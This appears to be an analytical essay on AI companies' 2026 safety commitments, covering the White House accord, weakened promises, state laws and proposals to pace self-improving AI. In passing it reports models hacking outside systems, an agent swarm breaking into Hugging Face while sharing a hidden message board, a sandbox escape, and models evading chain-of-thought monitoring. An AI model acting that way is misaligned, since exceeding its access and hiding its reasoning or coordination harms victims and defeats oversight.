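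IBM's record looks much better on general openness. Two of the four people behind the White House study also worked on Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* for 2025. The index gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score of any company, compared with an average of about 41. It covers topics such as training data and computing power, so the score doesn't show that IBM guards its weights or tests its models for dangerous abilities. But it suggests that the company's silence about weights and testing wasn't part of a general habit of secrecy. Openness is also less risky for IBM, because it has few secrets that a frontier laboratory would want.

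### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed new voluntary promises at a White House lunch with Donald Trump. They were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump called the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name suggests more than the text contains.

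The text is about a page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it, under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
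2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that problems are dealt with.

Large companies already check their accounts in much the same way, with managers, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. That system works as well as it does because outside auditors follow detailed common standards and can lose their licences. AI auditing has no settled standards, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop some. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, mentions a standard that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with advice from several AI companies. She also points out that the six companies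 had already adopted several of the accord's practices, so those parts required nothing new of them.

The clause about hacking is different because it promises a result. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists recent incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. If the accord had been in force a few months earlier, at least OpenAI and Anthropic would have broken it. Outsiders can check this clause fairly well, at least when the victim notices the intrusion, and it is probably the most informative part of the accord.

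The second layer depends on whether managers act on the problems a safety team finds. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that the companies have given their word but the law does not hold them to it. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the accord creates no new rules or penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Breaking it might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has sued companies for deceiving consumers by breaking their own privacy policies, and it could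 in theory treat a broken safety promise the same way. But deception would be hard to prove with wording as loose as "robust internal controls".

Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the accord, according to Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, which draws on reports in Semafor and Politico. The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and Huang helped win over the other guests. A company that drafts its own obligations will usually choose ones it can accept. But rivals who had been suing and insulting one another agreed on a text within days, which Congress had not managed to do. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

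Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. The two companies are the largest providers of cloud computing, and Microsoft has its own superintelligence team. IBM did not sign either, and neither did any Chinese laboratory or any of the new companies that exist to automate AI research, such as Discovery Loop. Nvidia signed, but the accord's four layers concern models and do not cover chips, which are Nvidia's main contribution to AI.

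Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role, and open to public checking. The accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did, because it covers only frontier models. It also adds independent audits and a board committee. But it is hardly more precise, and it is less open to public checking, since the 2023 commitments at least required companies to report their models' abilities and limits. It does not mention protecting model weights, and none of its four layers restricts what a company may build or how far AI may take over AI research.

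The accord originally had no timetable. In early December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for standards on controls and for reviews by their boards, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. With these dates, outsiders can at least see whether the companies appoint anyone, and whom. The choice of auditor will matter a great deal. METR has publicly disagreed with a company it reviewed, but a firm hoping for repeat business might be less willing to do so.

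### Promises that companies changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first safety frameworks. It sorted models by level of danger and set safeguards for each level. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version, published in February 2026. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. *Time* reported that the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with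 outside review in some cases.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests of dangerous abilities often give unclear results, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that one company can't reach the highest levels of security without a government's help. Kaplan's argument has some force, but Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The difference was that it might soon have had to pause, which would have been expensive.

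The new promise will seldom bind Anthropic. Its rivals are so close that it can nearly always doubt it is in the lead, and outsiders can't show that it misjudged the risk. The risk reports are an improvement, because outsiders can read them, and METR has reviewed one. Anthropic replaced a promise about what it would do with one about what it would disclose. Nine months later, it delayed a training run without having promised to.

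Anthropic had made a similar change earlier, in May 2025. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with a new and stricter level of protection, it narrowed what that level required, so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. In the White House study, Anthropic had been the only one of the 16 companies to get the point for a programme against insider threats.

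In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. These were weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that broke international norms, anything likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose went against human rights or international law.

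That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles, including its promise about weapons. It also lacked some of the necessary security approvals, so it might not have won anyway.

In February 2025, Google removed its entire 2018 list of things it would not do with AI. An employee or a journalist could use that list to check whether a contract broke the rules. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and efforts to follow "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and almost any contract can be defended under those terms. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, explained the change in a blog post, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead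 it. Google's open-ended 2026 deal with the Pentagon would have been hard to reconcile with the 2018 list.

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise would be enormously expensive to keep. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is likely enough to succeed, so the promise is less specific than the number in it makes it look. By late 2026 the heads of several laboratories thought AGI was very near, if not already here, and OpenAI was competing with all of them. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that none of them met the conditions, and no outsider could show otherwise.

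In 2018 OpenAI treated a careful rival's lead as a reason to stop competing. But under the safety framework it revised in April 2025, OpenAI could relax its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it didn't meaningfully add to the danger.

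In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it would use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far on this problem over the next four years.

Even if OpenAI had fully kept this promise, it would have meant less than it seemed to, because the 20 percent was a share of the computing power the company had in 2023. If the company had 100 units then, set aside 20, and tripled its total every year, those 20 units would be about 7 percent of the total after one year, 2 percent after two, and a quarter of 1 percent after four.

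By most accounts OpenAI didn't keep the promise. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI could count safety work elsewhere in the company towards the total, but it has never published figures that would let anyone check.

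Anthropic and Google both cited competition when they changed their promises, and the exception OpenAI wrote for itself also refers to it. The companies made these promises when they were easy to keep, and weakened them as keeping them became harder. But a list of changed promises makes companies look unreliable because it leaves out the ones they kept. Anthropic, for example, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance even though this lost it the Pentagon's business. Those limits apply to what customers may do with a model, however, and a company can refuse one customer and still keep up with its competitors. A promise to stop training is much harder to keep, because the company would fall behind its rivals.

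### Which promises are now law

Three American states have turned some of the voluntary promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, as The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026. An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This requirement will make something like the third layer of the White House accord compulsory for the large frontier developers the law covers.

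The Californian law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models. Internal use matters for the Singularity because a loop of AI improving AI would run mostly on unreleased models. None of the 2023 promises clearly covered such use.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors could also sue over a false statement about safety.

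IBM almost certainly falls outside the Californian law, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. The Granite model that Wang and colleagues scored has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

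None of these laws would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. A company in California must follow its safety framework while it is in force, but can rewrite it at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

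## Limits on AI proposed by the companies that build it

In the second half of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on the kind of AI they were building, including a speed limit on self-improving AI. Both companies also kept training more capable models. These actions don't easily fit either the view that the companies wanted a Singularity or the view that they wanted to prevent one.

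The companies' earlier requests were milder. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei asked the government to require tests of advanced models for dangers that included loss of control and automated AI research. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework developed preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, far more fully than the thresholds for dangerous models or the methods for measuring them.

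In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories signed a letter about slowing down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The blogger Reece (2026) quotes their statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". News followed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that alarm grew as people learned that the models had shared a message board for months and that OpenAI had discovered this only after the break-in.

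### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

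He uses "pacing" to mean developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, with outsiders confirming that it has. Companies would keep training models. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when others proposed one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have such faults, and he believes that even one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

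His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of its own employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
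3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators don't slow AI development themselves, but a limit on its speed would be nearly useless without them, because the restricted work would happen out of public view. They also make Anthropic's later promises easier to check than most promises by AI companies.

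### Five principles for a law

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, quotes much of the detail.

- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use a new one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
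- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- The government helps to pace the frontier as a whole.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This would give officials power over the work that matters most for a Singularity. California law only requires companies to report on their own assessments of such work.

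Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. Anthropic has for years used its models for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, which he calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor and that one builds another, with no person intervening or understanding the process. He thinks this may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to do. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly better model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

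A fixed wait would rule out a literal singularity but still allow very fast progress. In David Chalmers's example, infinitely many generations of machines fit into four years because the intervals between them shrink towards zero. With a wait, no model can help to improve its successors until 60 or 90 days after its training ends. At most 24 rounds of feedback then fit into four years if the wait is 60 days, and 16 if it is 90. If AI's ability doubled with each round, 16 rounds would multiply it by about 65,000.

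Amodei's proposal also depends heavily on what counts as research that improves capabilities. It would let a company use its new model for safety research immediately. But some of the main advances in safety have come out of general progress in AI and also contributed to it, so a company could describe a good deal of ordinary research as safety work. The embedded evaluators would have to decide which research qualified.

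### Fourteen days

Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said that it might get longer. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.

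Fourteen days is also short compared with the time between models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) dates the listing of GPT-6.2 Astra to November 18, 76 days later. A 14-day wait is 18 percent of that gap, while a wait of 60 to 90 days is 79 to 118 percent. Under the longer wait, researchers would usually have to work with the model before the latest one. The comparison is rough because the wait starts when training ends, usually some time before release, and because GPT-6.2 may be more of an update than a new generation.

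The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promise is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if no progress happened during the waits, six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, but after the second essay he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

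Even the figure of 84 days overstates how much Anthropic's waits would delay research, as Häggström recognises, because research continues during them. Suppose that each new model makes research 25 percent faster than the one before. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 14 ÷ 1.25 = 11.2 days with the new one. They lose 2.8 days per model, or about 17 days over six generations.

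Lifland's much more detailed model produces similar results. If companies used the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians with a wide spread, and Lifland assumes the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks practising the method is useful in itself, but he wants a wait of more than 90 days.

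Häggström's moral objection is harder to answer than his arithmetic. He argues that anyone who is on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, without waiting for competitors to do the same. Amodei has not said that Anthropic is on such a course, and he thinks that careful development can make the risks very small. He would probably also point to competition. In the example above, a 90-day wait delays each model by 18 days, so after five models Anthropic would be 90 days behind where it would have been. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that adopted the legal wait alone could easily lose any lead it had. That explains why Anthropic chose 14 days, but it answers Häggström only if the world is safer with Anthropic near the front.

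### The six-week delay and the other steps

Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the models' weights and improve their alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

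Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may sell its next model six weeks late, which matters a great deal to a company with close rivals. But its researchers keep working in the meantime, and training can use whatever they find before it starts. A measure can therefore be expensive for the company and still do little to slow the loop.

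Some other steps concern misuse and security more than speed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up. The pause does not by itself stop Anthropic from using the models in its own research. The company also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

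The transfer of staff may do more to slow AI. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical people from improving models to safety and security, and on November 30 Amodei said over 100 more were moving, including several of the most senior. If those people were good at making models more capable, that work should go more slowly while they are away, unless AI agents can replace them.

### OpenAI's warning and its pauses

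OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for enforced limits before either of Amodei's essays appeared. In *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026), he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wanted companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars", minimum standards developers would have to meet before going further. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime.

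Pachocki's main technical worry was monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. To keep this text accurate, the company tries not to reward or punish what the model writes there. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less dependable because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it down. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, and Axios reported that it was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. Pachocki thought it was also considerably better aligned than its predecessor.

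In the same essay he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He added, with unusual openness, that he did not think researchers should collectively pursue a great acceleration.

OpenAI has slowed down twice, for short periods. Axios reported that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. The second pause came after a research model escaped from a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, and gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

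OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, but it may have slowed AI more than Anthropic's six-week delay to its training run will, because it stopped work that was already under way. OpenAI was reacting to its own failures, and it had to find out how the model had got out before it could safely go on. Any company might do the same after a factory accident, whatever it thought about superintelligence. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution because no incident prompted it.

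### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

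The limits concern more than alignment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that, even with perfect alignment, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". I. J. Good required a safe ultraintelligent machine to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Altman and Brockman doubt that docility would be enough if people couldn't understand its instructions.

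They suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model processes the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. The perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

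Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04, so the perplexity is about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

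Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's own scores eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the scores measure how well models predict computer code kept out of their training data. The table converts the log-perplexities that overfeed.news reports, assuming natural logarithms. Its last column is a geometric mean, the appropriate average for perplexity.

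| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small changes in perplexity can evidently go with large changes in ability. OpenAI thinks a similar run of advances in basic training could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

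The measure has some advantages. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a supporter, who posts as Tenobrus, arguing that it is much better than counting computing power, since much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on chips would miss those efficiency gains, but a better-trained model gets a better score however few chips it needed.

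Perplexity also leaves out a great deal. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its score. Two laboratories could start with models of equal perplexity, and one could make its model far more capable through reinforcement learning. Scores are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text and adjust for differences in tokenization. Perplexity also fits badly with OpenAI's first principle, that the limits should be relative to people. People are poor at predicting the next token, and models overtook them at it long before models could do research, so a perplexity of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular distance above human intelligence.

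OpenAI did not propose a number for the first limit or set a timetable. Constantin points out that it also didn't say who would check that laboratories complied or what would happen to one that didn't. The Institute for Security and Technology had found much the same gaps in the company's June framework. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

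That description of the text is nearly right, since a limit without a number can't stop anybody. But OpenAI wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and its chief scientist had said in September that such monitoring was getting harder. If the company took its principle seriously, its current models might already be close to the first threshold.

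### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, released a statement whose signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers share a distrust of Anthropic, but some want AI to slow down and others want it to speed up.

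Amodei's second essay, 12 days later, reads in part like a reply. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and rivals then copy them. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says these companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

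In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports two of the sacrifices he claimed in October: Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works better if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards good practice and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad bargain if even the best practice is inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence. Amodei replies that the strategy works less well from there, but nobody has measured how much less.

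### The case against slowing down

Amodei is asking for a slowdown, but he considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits would arrive later. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince the company.

Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training better models quickly is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders need good models to repair important systems before attackers get equally good ones. He also observes that safety methods have tended to come from general progress. For example, monitoring the chain of thought became possible only when models began to reason in text.

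These are good reasons to have built today's models, but they don't show that companies should build the next ones as fast as possible. If researchers can learn as much about safety from current models as Amodei says, they have plenty to study during a slowdown. Defenders can also use existing models to find flaws while companies delay new ones. Defenders' position gets worse only if attackers' models keep improving, so the argument about defence depends largely on what rivals and China do.

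Lifland thinks Amodei underestimates how much time safety needs. He expects making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China refused a deal, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He would also rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than let them proceed whenever they can show a model is safe. Inspectors can count chips more reliably than anyone can yet judge the risks of a new model.

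### How each reading explains the proposals

One reading of the proposals is that Anthropic and OpenAI want superintelligence and are trying to make sure that they survive building it. Neither has asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI's limits loosen with time, and Amodei's speed limit would allow many more generations of models. Both companies have also continued their research on self-improvement. The day before both proposals appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its own Gemini models. This reading doesn't easily explain why Amodei wants officials to be able to stop Anthropic's training runs, since a company could keep the public's trust with a much weaker proposal.

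The companies' requests for rules fit the resistance reading better than their research does. Full recursive self-improvement is Good's loop running without people, and Amodei has asked Congress to prevent it. Both companies also want rules that bind their rivals, which would let them slow down without losing customers. An established company could also gain from such rules because embedded evaluators and repeated risk assessments take up a larger share of a start-up's budget. But a company that wanted to prevent the loop could stop working on it, or at least adopt the 60-day wait, and OpenAI is still building an automated AI researcher.

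Amodei's position on other laws fits neither reading well. He wants states to be free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas, and he says that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Those positions could cost Anthropic a good deal of money and wouldn't bring a Singularity nearer. A company defending its shareholders would normally ask for a single national law and protection from lawsuits. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores is similar, since Pachocki admits that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

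Either fear of a catastrophe or concern for reputation could explain these details. Anthropic was selling shares while more than a thousand people were calling it unsafe, and a break-in and an escape had embarrassed OpenAI. Companies give up little by supporting a strict law that Congress has not passed. The scores OpenAI has begun to publish may eventually help distinguish between the two explanations. If it reports that it can no longer monitor its models well, and then trains one with a much lower perplexity anyway, outsiders will know that its first threshold did not constrain it.
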